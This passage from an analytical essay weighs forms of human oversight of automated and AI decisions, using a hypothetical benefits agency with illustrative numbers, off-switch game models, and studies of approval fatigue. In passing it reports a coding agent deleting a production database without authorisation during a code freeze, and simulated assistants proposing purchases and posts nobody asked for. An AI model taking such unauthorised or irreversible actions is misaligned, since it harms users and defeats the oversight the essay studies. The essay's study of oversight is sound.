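That outcome can differ between actions. The agency could block stop orders until someone approves them and let renewals proceed unless someone objects. Both rules continue payments when nobody responds, at the risk of overpaying some people. LERA's axioms, read literally, would forbid the second rule for renewals whose effects cannot be reversed, unless someone could approve those renewals as a group in advance.

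### A purpose with checks along the way

*The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead applies the compulsory judgement to the purposes and standards that govern an AI system. It argues that people or institutions must authorise and revise these, even if machines carry out the routine checks. (The Liu here is Haoran Liu, not the author of LERA.)

Li and colleagues begin with a limit on what a system can learn from its own records. A reference in a scientific paper may list an author, a title, a journal and a year, yet refer to an article that does not exist. A reader who has only the paper cannot tell whether the article exists, and neither can ten automated monitors that read only the paper. Finding out requires a search of the literature. Li and colleagues use the term "anchor" for any point where such outside information or judgement enters.

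An anchor need not be a person, since software can search a library catalogue. The argument about records therefore shows that a system may need outside information, but not that a human must provide it. The requirement for a human comes from a separate premise about authority. The paper considers only AI systems that serve human purposes and defines the "principal" as the person or institution entitled to set the goal. These terms make human authority over the goal almost true by definition. The paper leaves society to judge whether the principal's standard is legitimate.

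Li and colleagues also provide a rule for how often to check a long task. Suppose each step is right with a probability of at least *p*, provided that all the steps before it were right. The chance that *L* steps in a row are all right is then at least *p* multiplied by itself *L* times, or *p*^*L*. If the designer wants this figure to be at least a target *τ*, the longest permissible run between checks is:

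L* = ⌊ln τ / ln p⌋

The brackets mean rounding down. With *p* = 0.95 and *τ* = 0.5, the calculation gives 13.5, so the agent can take at most 13 steps before a check. The guaranteed chance of an error-free run is 51.3 per cent after 13 steps and 48.8 per cent after 14.

These values are illustrative, and a target of 0.5 is lenient, since nearly half of the runs could contain an error when they reach the check. A target of 0.9 would require a check every two steps. If each step were right 99 per cent of the time, a target of 0.5 would allow 68 steps between checks. A designer has to measure *p* for the particular system and task, and decide what counts as a step.

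The formula does not show that more checks make the final result safer. Li and colleagues consider a 100-step task in which each check corrects 99 per cent of the faulty work that reaches it. With checks 13 steps apart, the agent needs eight, and the chance that at least one of them leaves an error is at most 3.83 per cent. With a single check at the end, the chance that an error remains is at most 0.99 per cent, which is lower because only one check can fail.

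The comparison assumes that a checker can correct 100 steps of work as reliably as 13, which seems unlikely. A final check may also come too late. In 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a production database without authorisation during a code freeze. Li and colleagues therefore call for an additional check before any irreversible action. They leave open whether intermediate checks are worthwhile.

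The amount of checking needed depends on the task. For proof checking, people can review the specification in advance and leave almost all later checks to software. Sampled audits suit content moderation, while long agent tasks need checks along the way. People keep control of policy goals and research agendas, and they give final sign-off where rules require an accountable person, as in judicial decisions.

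### Acts, classes and purposes

A rule that "a human must approve" is incomplete until it specifies what the human approves. This could be each act, a class of similar acts or the purpose those acts serve.

| What someone judges | Example at the benefits agency | Judgements needed for 10,000 stops | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each act | Whether to stop this woman's payments | 10,000 | There may be little time for each file |
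| A class of acts | Whether software may stop payments when income exceeds a set limit | One for each rule | The rule may be wrong, or may not fit a particular case |
| The purpose | Whether to recover overpayments, and how much hardship to accept | One, until someone revises it | It leaves most of the details open |

Judging each act gives the reviewer the best chance of noticing an unusual fact, such as a one-off back payment. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that several coding agents, including Claude Code and Cursor, seek approval for each command by default. But at 15 minutes a file, 10,000 stop orders would take 2,500 hours to review, and Huang and Zhou's "approval fatigue" could set in long before the end.

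Judging a class of actions takes less work than judging each action separately. When a Clawdbot user chose "always allow", their judgement about one command also permitted later ones. Thareja and colleagues let edits to project files go ahead freely but require confirmation for submitting a computation to shared machines, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands.

LERA itself has moved in this direction. LERA Institute now says that not every action must wait for manual review, and that lower-risk, reversible actions may follow a faster path if they are properly authorised and covered by rules. It describes four levels of consequence, from L0, where mistakes are limited or recoverable, to L3, where actions are irreversible or failure is intolerable. At L3, judgement is a "hard gate". The faster path answers much of the complaint about delay, but it means that for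 many actions someone makes the judgement when writing the rule.

Whoever writes the rule can put an action in the wrong class. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lets agents send emails without waiting for approval, on the grounds that the user will receive a notice and can undo the action. But the recipient may read an email before the sender can recall it. If the email tells a claimant that her payments have ended, an apology an hour later does not fully undo the effect.

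A rule can also misstate what the law requires. Tan warns that approving a specification does not prove that it captures the real requirement. Robodebt's income averaging formula misstated the law, so a gate that checked only whether each debt followed the formula would have let the unfounded debts through.

Judging only the purpose requires the least human work and leaves the most decisions to the system. For example, Parliament might authorise the agency to recover overpayments while avoiding hardship. That purpose could justify either stopping a claimant's payments at once or writing to her first, and it leaves open how much hardship is too much. Someone still has to make those choices, even if they do so by setting a threshold in software.

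The agency can combine the three levels. Parliament could set the purpose, senior officials could approve the rules for proposing a stop, and any stop that would leave a household without income could require a caseworker's approval. Approval at one level would not replace approval at another. If nobody considered hospital stays when writing the rules, the claimant who came home from hospital last week needs someone to judge her own case.

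## The four roles compared in numbers

Whether the caseworker's silence should block a stop or let it go ahead depends on how often the software is right and how much harm a wrongful stop does. A small model, with figures made up for illustration, makes the comparison exact.

### A model of the benefits agency

Suppose the software's proposal to stop a payment is right with probability *g*. Carrying out a right proposal gains *B*, carrying out a wrong one loses *L*, and blocking either is worth 0.

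In this model, *r* is the chance that the caseworker answers in time. When she does, she approves right proposals with probability *a* and wrong ones with probability *b*. A perfect reviewer would have an *a* of 1 and a *b* of 0, while one who approves everything would have 1 for both.

Under a precondition, a stop takes effect only if she answers and approves it, so the average value of a proposal is:

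r[gaB − (1 − g)bL]

Under a veto, the proposals she never gets to also take effect:

r[gaB − (1 − g)bL] + (1 − r)[gB − (1 − g)L]

If she reviews equally well in both roles, they differ only in the second term. The veto is then better exactly when an unreviewed stop is worth carrying out, that is, when *gB* > (1 − *g*)*L*. Her skill does not affect this choice, because the choice concerns only the proposals she misses.

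Suppose the software is right 95 per cent of the time. The caseworker approves 95 per cent of right proposals and 30 per cent of wrong ones, and she answers in time for 60 per cent of all proposals. The gain from a right proposal is 1. If 1 represents £100, a loss of 10 matches the £1,000 of harm in earlier examples, and a loss of 50 might be the harm to a claimant who falls behind with the rent and has to move.

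| Loss from a wrongful stop (*L*) | Carry out everything unreviewed | Veto | Precondition | Never act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 50 | −1.55 | −0.53 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 100 | −4.05 | −1.98 | −0.36 | 0 |

At a loss of 10, the veto is worth £18 more per proposal than the precondition, because most of the stops the caseworker misses are right. At a loss of 50, the few wrong ones outweigh the right ones. The two roles are worth the same at a loss of 19, because there are 19 right proposals for every wrong one.

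If a wrongful stop loses as much as 100 right ones gain, making the caseworker's approval a precondition is worse than abandoning the automated proposals and never acting, because she still approves three in ten of the wrongful stops she reads. Even at a loss of 50, the precondition is worse than never acting if she approves more than 36 per cent of wrong proposals.

The case for the veto gets stronger as the software gets more accurate. If the software were right 99 per cent of the time, the two roles would be equal at a loss of 99, so the veto would be better at a loss of 50. But the agency has to know how accurate its software is. If it believes the figure is 99 per cent when it is 95, it will choose the veto, expect a value of 0.67 per proposal and get −0.53, which is 0.62 less than the precondition would have given. The opposite mistake, choosing the precondition when the figure is 99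 per cent, gives up only 0.20. An agency that cannot tell which figure is correct therefore has a good reason to make approval a precondition.

### How often experts miss a rare error

A reviewer could plausibly approve 30 per cent of wrong proposals, because experts can miss that many errors when errors are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 100 test mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. About 1 per cent of all the mammograms they read during that time showed cancer, and they missed 30 per cent of the test cancers. When six of the radiologists later read the same 100 mammograms in a single session, they missed 12 per cent of the cancers.

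The later session took place in a laboratory, and the radiologists knew it was a study, so rarity may not explain the whole difference. But the size of the difference matters a great deal in the model. At a loss of 50, a reviewed proposal is worth 0.15 if the caseworker approves 30 per cent of wrong proposals and 0.60 if she approves 12 per cent. If better software makes errors rarer, she may become worse at spotting those that remain.

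### Spot checks and escalation

Suppose the agency instead picks 60 per cent of proposals at random, holds them until the caseworker has decided, and lets the rest go ahead. If *r* now stands for the share she checks, this binding spot check has the same value as the veto, because in both cases she reviews 60 per cent of proposals and the other 40 per cent take effect unseen. A veto whose holder is often away therefore works like an unplanned spot check.

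If the loss is 50, she would have to check more than 91 per cent of proposals for either arrangement to do better than never acting. Random selection is therefore a poor way to protect claimants when mistakes are very harmful.

Escalation can do better because the software is meant to send her the doubtful files. If the 60 per cent it sends her contain 90 per cent of the wrong proposals, the value rises from 0.63 to 0.74 at a loss of 10, and from −0.53 to about zero at a loss of 50. For escalation to beat the precondition at a loss of 50, the files she sees would have to contain about 95 per cent of the wrong proposals. These figures optimistically assume that she judges the doubtful files as well as any others.

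### When advice is as good as a binding power

Suppose the manager who receives the caseworker's advice knows all the probabilities and wants the best result for everyone affected. Out of 10,000 proposals, 9,500 are right and 500 are wrong. If the caseworker reviewed them all, she would reject 475 of the right ones and 350 of the wrong ones.

A proposal she rejects is therefore still more likely to be right than wrong, but the manager should follow the rejection unless the loss from a wrongful stop is below about 1.36 (475 divided by 350). At a loss of 10 or more, this ideal manager would never overrule a rejection, so making rejections binding would add nothing. The manager would also let unanswered proposals go ahead at a loss of 10 and block them at 50, matching the better of the two binding roles in each case.

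Binding power matters mainly when the manager weighs advice badly or has other interests. At a loss of 50, overruling even 9 per cent of rejections at random would wipe out the whole value of the cases the caseworker had reviewed. People can easily err more often than that. Participants in Berger and colleagues' datasets, for example, rejected most of the correct AI advice they needed.

Suppose a wrongful stop causes a loss of 50, but the agency counts only 10 because the claimant bears the rest. The manager will still follow every rejection, but she will let proposals go ahead when the caseworker has not answered. The result is −0.53, the same as under a formal veto, because the manager already follows the caseworker's rejections. Only a precondition would prevent the unreviewed stops.

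### Two approvals in a row

An agency worried about wrongful stops could require a second signature. In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988), the economists Sah and Stiglitz analysed organisations in which a project needs approval from several levels in turn, with each level reviewing only what the one below has approved. They assumed that all reviewers have the same error rates and judge independently.

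With two such reviewers, the chance that a correct stop gets through falls from 95 to about 90 per cent. The chance for a wrong stop falls much more, from 30 to 9 per cent. If the loss is 50, the value of a reviewed case rises from 0.15 to 0.63.

Adding a second review can make the first worth its cost. If each review costs 0.2, a single reviewer leaves the agency slightly worse off than never acting. Two reviewers leave it 0.25 better off than never acting, after deducting the cost of having the second read the 92 per cent of cases that the first approves.

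Further signatures bring less and less, because each also rejects some right proposals. When reviews are free, Sah and Stiglitz's formula for the best number of levels becomes, in the agency's terms:

n = ln(β ln b / ln a) / ln(a/b), where β = (1 − g)L / gB

At a loss of 50, this gives about 3.6 reviewers. Four reviewers are worth 0.754 per case and three are worth 0.747, so the fourth adds only 0.007. If each review costs 0.05, three reviewers are best. More generally, Sah and Stiglitz found that an organisation should have fewer levels if reviews are expensive or most proposals are good.

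These values apply only when everyone answers. If two reviewers each answer 60 per cent of the time, independently of each other, both will answer only 36 per cent of the time. At a loss of 50, requiring both signatures would still raise the value per proposal from 0.09 to 0.23. At a loss of 10, it would lower the value from 0.45 to 0.29, because too many rightful stops would lapse. Sah and Stiglitz also point out that, of the arrangements they compare, sequential approvals can cause the longest delays.

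The larger doubt is whether the reviewers are independent. If the second reviewer approves 60 per cent of the wrong proposals that the first approved, twice her usual rate, the value of a reviewed case at a loss of 50 is 0.41 instead of 0.63. If she copies the first answer, the value stays at 0.15, even though the agency pays for two reviews.

When two nurses check a drug in hospital, the second check is often not independent of the first. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, cites observations in which nurses carried out more than 90 per cent of the required double checks, but only about 1 per cent were fully independent. In most of the others, the second nurse had cues from the first, and those checks did not significantly reduce errors. *Oncology nurses‘ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older comparison that found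 2.12 errors per 1,000 medications with two checkers and 2.98 with one. That is 29 per cent fewer errors, whereas two independent reviewers in the agency example would cut the wrongful stops that get through by 70 per cent.

### The value of waiting for a judge

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) presents a well-known AI safety model of when a machine would choose to wait for a person's judgement. In the game, a robot can take an action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, a person either allows the action or switches the robot off. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the person, but it does not know the action's value to her, *U*.

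A perfect judge allows the action only if *U* is positive. The advantage of waiting over the robot's best choice without her is then:

E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

E means the average over everything the robot thinks possible. The first term is the average result when the judge blocks every harmful action. The second is what the robot would get by always acting or never acting. The difference is never negative, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the rule that free information cannot make a rational decision-maker worse off on average.

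In the agency example, a perfect caseworker who always answered would gain 0.95 per proposal. At a loss of 10, the software could gain 0.45 by carrying out every proposal, so waiting for her is worth 0.50. At a loss of 50, its best alternative is to do nothing, which gains 0, so waiting is worth the full 0.95.

Waiting for a fallible judge can be a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. The caseworker's judgement is much more reliable than a toddler's, but waiting for her answer is worth only 0.30 at a loss of 10 and 0.15 at a loss of 50. Waiting has negative value if the loss is below 1.36, when the software should act without waiting, or above about 60, when it should do nothing.

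The robot's confidence also matters, because a robot that is certain of an action's value has nothing to learn from a person who might answer wrongly. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly concludes that a robot facing an imperfectly rational person will keep its off switch only if it is uncertain what she wants. A gate like Liu's operates regardless of the software's confidence, so the gate is more valuable when that confidence is misplaced.

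The original game also assumes that the person knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its example, a person wants an AI system to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs an old or a new operating system, and the AI knows which of the two its code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely.

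| Her operating system | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 3 | −5 |
| New | −1 | 5 |

If the AI always waits, the human does best to allow the code on the new system and forbid it on the old one, and the average payoff is 1. If the AI runs old code without asking and waits only when the code is new, the average rises to 1.75. Old code does little harm on the wrong system, so asking about it prevents more good deletions than bad ones.

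This supports an auxiliary role when each side has information the other lacks. The case for that role is weaker if they can share it. Garber and colleagues show that if one side can pass on everything it has observed, the other can safely have sole authority. If the AI shows her which code it has, she can allow only the two matching combinations, which raises the average to 2, higher than under either of the other arrangements. At the benefits agency, showing the caseworker the mismatched records may therefore help more than taking cases away from her.

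### Which role suits which case

With the agency's figures, the size of the possible loss largely determines the best arrangement.

| Arrangement | When it does best | Loss from a wrongful stop in the example |
|---|---|---|
| No review | Errors are cheap, and reviewers would reject too many right proposals | Below 1.36 |
| Veto | An unreviewed action is worth taking on average, but review still improves it | 1.36 to 19 |
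| Precondition | An unreviewed action is not worth taking, but an approved one is | 19 to about 60 |
| No action | Even an approved action does more harm than good on average | Above about 60 |

Escalation can replace a veto or a precondition if the software reliably detects its own errors, and advice can replace either one if the decision-maker judges well and takes everyone's losses into account.

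Some engineering guidance sorts actions by their stakes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* requires approval only for irreversible or high-stakes actions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) would keep a person in the loop for decisions above a certain value or about vulnerable people. Neither scheme, as described, has a level for actions so harmful that a fallible approver is not enough. In the agency example, that level begins at a loss of about 60.

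The bands depend on the gain as well as the loss. Suppose the software proposes to renew a disabled man's benefit, where a rightful renewal is a gain of 20 because it keeps him in his home, and a wrongful one is a loss of 1. Letting unanswered renewals go ahead is then better if more than one in 21 is right.

### What the figures leave out

The comparison holds *r*, *a* and *b* fixed, but a reviewer may behave differently in each role. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) warns that frequent or hurried requests can make reviews worse, which is a greater risk when every stop needs approval. At a loss of 50, a caseworker who approved everything on time would lower the precondition's value from 0.09 to −1.55. A veto held by someone who properly examined 60 per cent of the files would be clearly better, at −0.53. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) makes the general point that a person who actually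 monitors a system and can intervene may provide better oversight than one whose approval is perfunctory.

The agency can measure these rates instead of assuming them. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) suggests planting known faults to see how many a reviewer catches, and comparing her review time with the time available. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends similar tests, with the planted actions blocked before they can do harm. But the test has to be large enough. If a caseworker approved 30 out of 100 planted wrongful stops, the 95 per cent interval for her true rate would be about 21 to 39 per cent. That range includes 36 per cent, the rate at which her approval is no longer worthwhile for a loss of 50.

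Planting faults may also make her more alert. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) found that students searching for rare letters on a screen missed fewer when the researchers added extra trials with known targets. The benefit depended on the planted targets closely resembling the real ones, so an agency would have to plant the kinds of mistake its software makes.

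In the model, the caseworker's silence is also unrelated to the case. In practice, she may leave the confusing files until last. If 10 per cent of the proposals she never reached were wrong, instead of 5 per cent, a veto would be better than a precondition only if the loss were below 9. An agency choosing between them should therefore measure the software's accuracy on unanswered proposals, which could be lower than its overall accuracy.

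Finally, the model adds up gains and losses across different people. At a loss of 10, the veto does better because the agency gains more from rightful stops than claimants lose from wrongful ones, but those claimants receive none of the agency's gain. Some people would say that each of them has a right to have someone consider her case before her payments stop. Raising *L* does not capture that right. If the loss were high enough, the agency would stop nobody's payments, whereas the right would allow it to stop them after a fair hearing, even if the hearing reached the wrong answer.

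## Does compulsory approval secure responsibility?

A claimant who has lost her payments may want more than a low error rate. She may want to know that someone considered her case, and who it was. The main argument for compulsory approval that does not rest on accuracy starts from this wish, and Liu appeals to it in accepting delay for the sake of accountability. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. Someone must be answerable for any action that could do serious harm.
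2. People are answerable only for what they have authorised.
3. Only a compulsory judgement ensures that someone has authorised the action.
4. The person who gives the approval has in fact judged the action.

If all of this is true, no serious action should go ahead without a person's approval, even when the software makes fewer mistakes than that person does. "Answerable" here means that others can ask her for reasons, blame her if the reasons are bad, and expect her to help put things right.

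### The responsibility gap

In an influential paper, *The Responsibility Gap*, the philosopher Andreas Matthias (2004) argued that nobody may be responsible for what a learning machine does. We normally hold a machine's operator or manufacturer responsible because they control it, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives. But a machine that learns from experience can behave in ways that neither could have predicted. Matthias concluded that society must either stop using such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept harms for which nobody is responsible in the usual sense.

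Suppose the agency's software has learned to propose stopping payments to claimants whose payslips arrive late. No programmer chose that rule, and the caseworkers may not know it exists. Compulsory approval appears to close this gap in responsibility by requiring a person to decide whether to accept each proposal before any payment stops.

The best objection is that an institution can answer for a harm that no individual controlled. Employers often have to pay for their employees' mistakes, and manufacturers for defective products, without being personally at fault. The agency could likewise restore the claimant's payments, compensate her and explain what went wrong, although nobody had approved stopping the payments. It could do this better than a caseworker, who has no budget for compensation.

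Institutional liability is less satisfying when the claimant wants someone to blame, because an agency cannot feel guilt and taxpayers fund the compensation it pays. A duty on the agency is still enough if it owes her mainly money and a correction, but not if it owes her an account from someone who chose to do this to her.

Matthias's responsibility gap also does not arise in every automated decision. Officials chose Robodebt's formula and could have checked it, so an inquiry could find out who had adopted it and who had kept it running.

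### Answerable without having approved

It seems unfair to blame a caseworker for a stop she never saw. If she approves an action, it becomes partly hers, because she has considered it and let it happen. This is the best reason to tie responsibility to authorisation.

But people also answer for what they fail to prevent. A lifeguard who watches a swimmer drown is answerable for the death, even though he authorised nothing. Similarly, a caseworker with a veto who reads the file, sees the mistake and lets the Friday deadline pass is surely answerable for the wrongful stop, although she never approved it. The managers who gave her four days to review 400 names may be answerable too.

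A more defensible premise is that people are answerable only for what they had a fair chance to control. This also fits Matthias's account of control, but it does not imply that approval must be compulsory, because a working veto or power over the agency's rules can also give someone a fair chance. The advantage of compulsory approval is then mostly that it provides evidence, since it leaves a record that the caseworker did something.

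### Approving each stop or the whole system

That evidence is the best defence of the claim that only a compulsory judgement ensures authorisation. The objection is that people can authorise a system in advance, and so be answerable for its actions without approving each one.

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018) developed a theory of this kind in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. The phrase "meaningful human control" came from the debate about autonomous weapons, where nearly everyone wanted such control but few had defined it. The theory sets two conditions. The first, "tracking", requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts about its environment. The second, "tracing", requires at least one person in the chain of design and use to understand what the system can do and to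 appreciate that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects.

Suppose the agency's reasons include avoiding hardship, but its software cannot take account of illness. When the software proposes to stop the payments of the woman who has just left hospital, it fails the tracking condition. If nobody at the agency understands the software well enough to know this, it probably fails the tracing condition too. A caseworker's signature would not necessarily fix either failure. A system could also meet both conditions even if nobody approved individual stops.

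This alternative has a weakness: someone has to know that the software responds to the right reasons, even in cases nobody foresaw. Reuben Binns's argument about individual justice in *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops* (2022) bears on those cases. Individual justice is the idea that a decision-maker should assess each case on its own merits and not by generalising from others. A model that learns from past cases can only generalise, so it treats the claimant like other people with similar records, however detailed those records are. The agency could add a field for hospital stays, but the records would still omit the next claimant's unusual circumstance. For Binns, individual justice therefore needs human judgement.

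Caseworkers generalise too. One who has met several dishonest claimants from the same employer may distrust the next. Two caseworkers may also treat identical files differently, which is unfair in another way. A benefits agency has good reason to care about both individual justice and consistency, so it has to balance them.

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the American law professor Aziz Huq concludes that none of four possible grounds justifies a general right to a human decision: that human decisions are more accurate, that people have an interest in taking part and receiving reasons, that machine decisions are too poorly reasoned or too little tailored to the individual, and that machine decisions harm others. He would usually prefer a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision", which people could enforce in court. At the agency, a claimant might then challenge the software's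 error rate for casual workers without asking for a caseworker to replace the software.

Huq's argument is strong where the agency is deciding a question of fact, such as how much the claimant earned. A caseworker's private hunch may be no easier to examine than a model, and the claimant can submit a payslip to either. The argument is weaker where the facts are settled and the question is whether to stop payments to someone recovering from surgery. Accurate predictions do not settle that question, and Binns's case for a human is most persuasive there.

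Both arguments concern what happens in the reviewer's mind. If a caseworker approves the stop without opening the file, the claimant has not received individual justice, and nobody has properly considered the hospital stay. The argument for compulsory approval therefore depends heavily on its last step, that the person who approves a decision also judges the case.

### Supervising an assistant for a day

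Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested what people approve when an AI agent repeatedly asks for permission. In the study, 113 people in the United States who did not work in software supervised a simulated assistant through one day of email, travel and errands. The assistant proposed 18 actions, 11 of which the day's tasks required. The other seven went beyond what the user had asked, and included buying a $25 airport lounge pass, reading private messages, and posting publicly that the user was travelling.

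One group had to approve or deny every action. For a second group, an AI model had decided beforehand which actions could run and which to refer to the participant, and it referred all seven overreaching actions. Participants in the third group wrote their own rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

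| Arrangement | People | Average number of requests | Overreaching actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model refers some actions | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| The user's own rules | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% |

After adjustment, participants who wrote their own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than those who approved every action (95 per cent interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than those with the model (3.2 to 25.8). Only the first difference remained reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Yan had recruited some of the rule-writers later without random assignment, but the gaps were somewhat larger among participants from the initial randomised recruitment.

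The rules decided very little in advance because participants set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which sent the decision back to them during the day. Participants personally approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group. Yan concludes that choosing "ask" is less cautious than it looks.

So far this favours compulsory approval of each act. But an exploratory analysis found that participants who had to decide on every action still approved 96 of the 238 overreaching requests they received, or 40.3 per cent. If approving an action makes someone answerable for it, these participants were answerable for many actions they had never asked for.

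They may have considered some of these actions and liked them. Yan classed an action as overreach if the day's tasks did not require it, even if the user might welcome it. Thirty of the 34 people in this group let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight. Excluding that call, the approval rate falls to about 32 per cent. Only seven approved the public post, while the group approved 94 per cent of the required actions, so they were not approving everything blindly. But they took only about eight seconds per action on average, and no real money or messages were at stake.

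Other results are harder to explain as considered choices. Before the simulated day, participants had said how the assistant should behave in various examples. In the rules group, 56 requests matched an example to which the same person had answered "never", and participants approved 24 of them. They may have changed their minds when they saw the details, but the study cannot show whether they did. Participants also felt about equally in control under all three arrangements, so a reviewer's confidence is poor evidence that her approval offers protection.

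### How often developers approve

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97 per cent of permission requests. That figure alone does not prove that users approve requests without checking them, since most of the commands are probably safe and a careful user would approve them too.

A better test is to plant a dangerous request. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research firm for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent when the dangerous request came early in a session and about 5 per cent when it came after 50 or more other requests.

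The company published these figures to explain why it was replacing most of the requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that people review badly. The testers were also working in a practice environment, where a destroyed file would have done them no harm, and they might have been more careful with their own work. But they would have had to let through far less to support the claim that approvers exercise judgement. They let through 86 per cent, whereas in the agency example with a loss of 50, a caseworker's approval stopped being worthwhile once she let through more than 36 per cent of wrong stops.

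Some people avoid the decision. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks turned off. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes another Anthropic study, in which new users approved everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions and more experienced users gave the agent more freedom. Experienced users may have learned when the agent is reliable, so they are not necessarily being careless.

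Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. How closely the practitioners examined an agent's work depended on trust, the importance of the task, time pressure and the possible consequences. Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the user may just be tired. In that case, the system would be treating approvals given without judgement as standing permission.

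Even an attentive user may not learn enough from the request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents involving agents and files, and found that user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, including some of the same reports, the request had not made the effect clear. For instance, a command to run a file called "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the file contains. Since people file reports when something has gone wrong, these numbers do not show how often approvals fail.

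The evidence that people approve actions without judging them is strongest for quick, frequent approvals of computer commands. Caseworkers who spend 15 minutes on a file are in a different position, and nobody has run the same test on them. But approval does not always involve judgement, so an institution that assumes it does needs evidence about its own reviewers.

### The nearest person takes the blame

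If a caseworker approves a stop without judging it, the record still names her as the approver. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, the nearest human may take the blame despite having had little control, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of Elish's examples is the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. A light on the control panel showed only that the system had signalled a valve to close. The valve had stuck open, and many accounts blamed the operators for failing to realise this.

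Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, cite a fatal 2018 crash involving one of Uber's self-driving test cars. The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes. It detected a woman crossing the road 5.6 seconds before hitting her, but its designers had not prepared it to recognise someone crossing outside a marked crossing. It warned the safety driver 0.2 seconds before impact, about the shortest time in which a person can react. The driver had been looking down, allegedly at her phone, so she was not blameless. But she alone faced criminal liability, even though investigators had found serious weaknesses in the company's safety culture.

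The safety driver could only interrupt the car. In the 2019 fire at Notre-Dame cathedral, which Chiodo and colleagues also discuss, a person had to confirm the fire before the brigade was called, because French fire alarms do not call it automatically. The employee who received the alarm was on his third day of work and unsupervised, and the message did not say exactly where the fire was. A guard went up to the wrong attic, and more than half an hour passed between the first alarm and the call to the brigade. An investigator could easily name the people who had failed to confirm the fire, but it would be harder to argue that they deserved most of the blame.

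Compulsory approval can make it easy to identify who approved a decision without making it fair to hold that person responsible. It may even reduce accountability overall, if managers and suppliers can point to the approver's signature to deflect blame.

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 such policies and argues that people generally cannot perform the oversight they require. It argues that the policies also do harm by making flawed or controversial algorithms look acceptable. For example, if critics say that an agency's software wrongly cuts people off from benefits, the agency can reply that a caseworker approves every decision to stop them. This moves attention from the agency's choice of software to the caseworker's diligence.

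Green would require an agency to show that it is appropriate to use an algorithm for the decision at all, and to provide evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public could then review this justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only after democratic approval.

This proposal keeps a compulsory judgement but gives it to people with the power to reject the software. It would put the burden of proof on the agency before any claimant lost money. But it cannot deal with a claimant's unusual circumstances, because nobody will know about them at that stage. The institution's review could also become a formality, particularly if the managers who want the software also write the evidence. Green's argument is a good reason not to rely on individual approvals alone, but it does not justify abolishing them where a claimant needs someone to look at her file.

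### Three kinds of human involvement

How fair it is to hold the caseworker answerable depends partly on what she could contribute. Chiodo and colleagues classify human involvement using an idea from the theory of computation. They treat the AI as a program that sometimes sends a question to an outside source, called an oracle, which here is a person. They call a question "real" if the person's answer could change the program's output, rather than only stop the program.

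| Kind | What the person can do | Example at the benefits agency |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | Let the process finish or halt it | The caseworker accepts or refuses a proposed stop |
| Endpoint action | Answer one real question, which settles the output | She chooses whether to stop the payments, reduce them or write for documents |
| Involved interaction | Answer real questions throughout, with no limit fixed in advance | She says that the extra income was a one-off, and the software recalculates and asks about hardship |

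By this classification, a caseworker who can only accept or refuse is a trivial monitor, even if her approval is compulsory. The label understates her role, because a refusal means the claimant keeps her income. Chiodo and colleagues acknowledge that such a gatekeeper may be crucial for safety. But the label does reflect how little the caseworker contributed to a proposal she may later have to answer for.

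They prefer involved interaction where possible, because the person can introduce facts and values early and notice problems before the end. They also claim that giving the person more influence unavoidably makes the result harder to explain and responsibility harder to assign. If a caseworker makes one choice at the end, others can easily say what she did. If she and the software have influenced each other through a dozen exchanges, it may be impossible to say whether she or the software caused a mistake, even with a full log.

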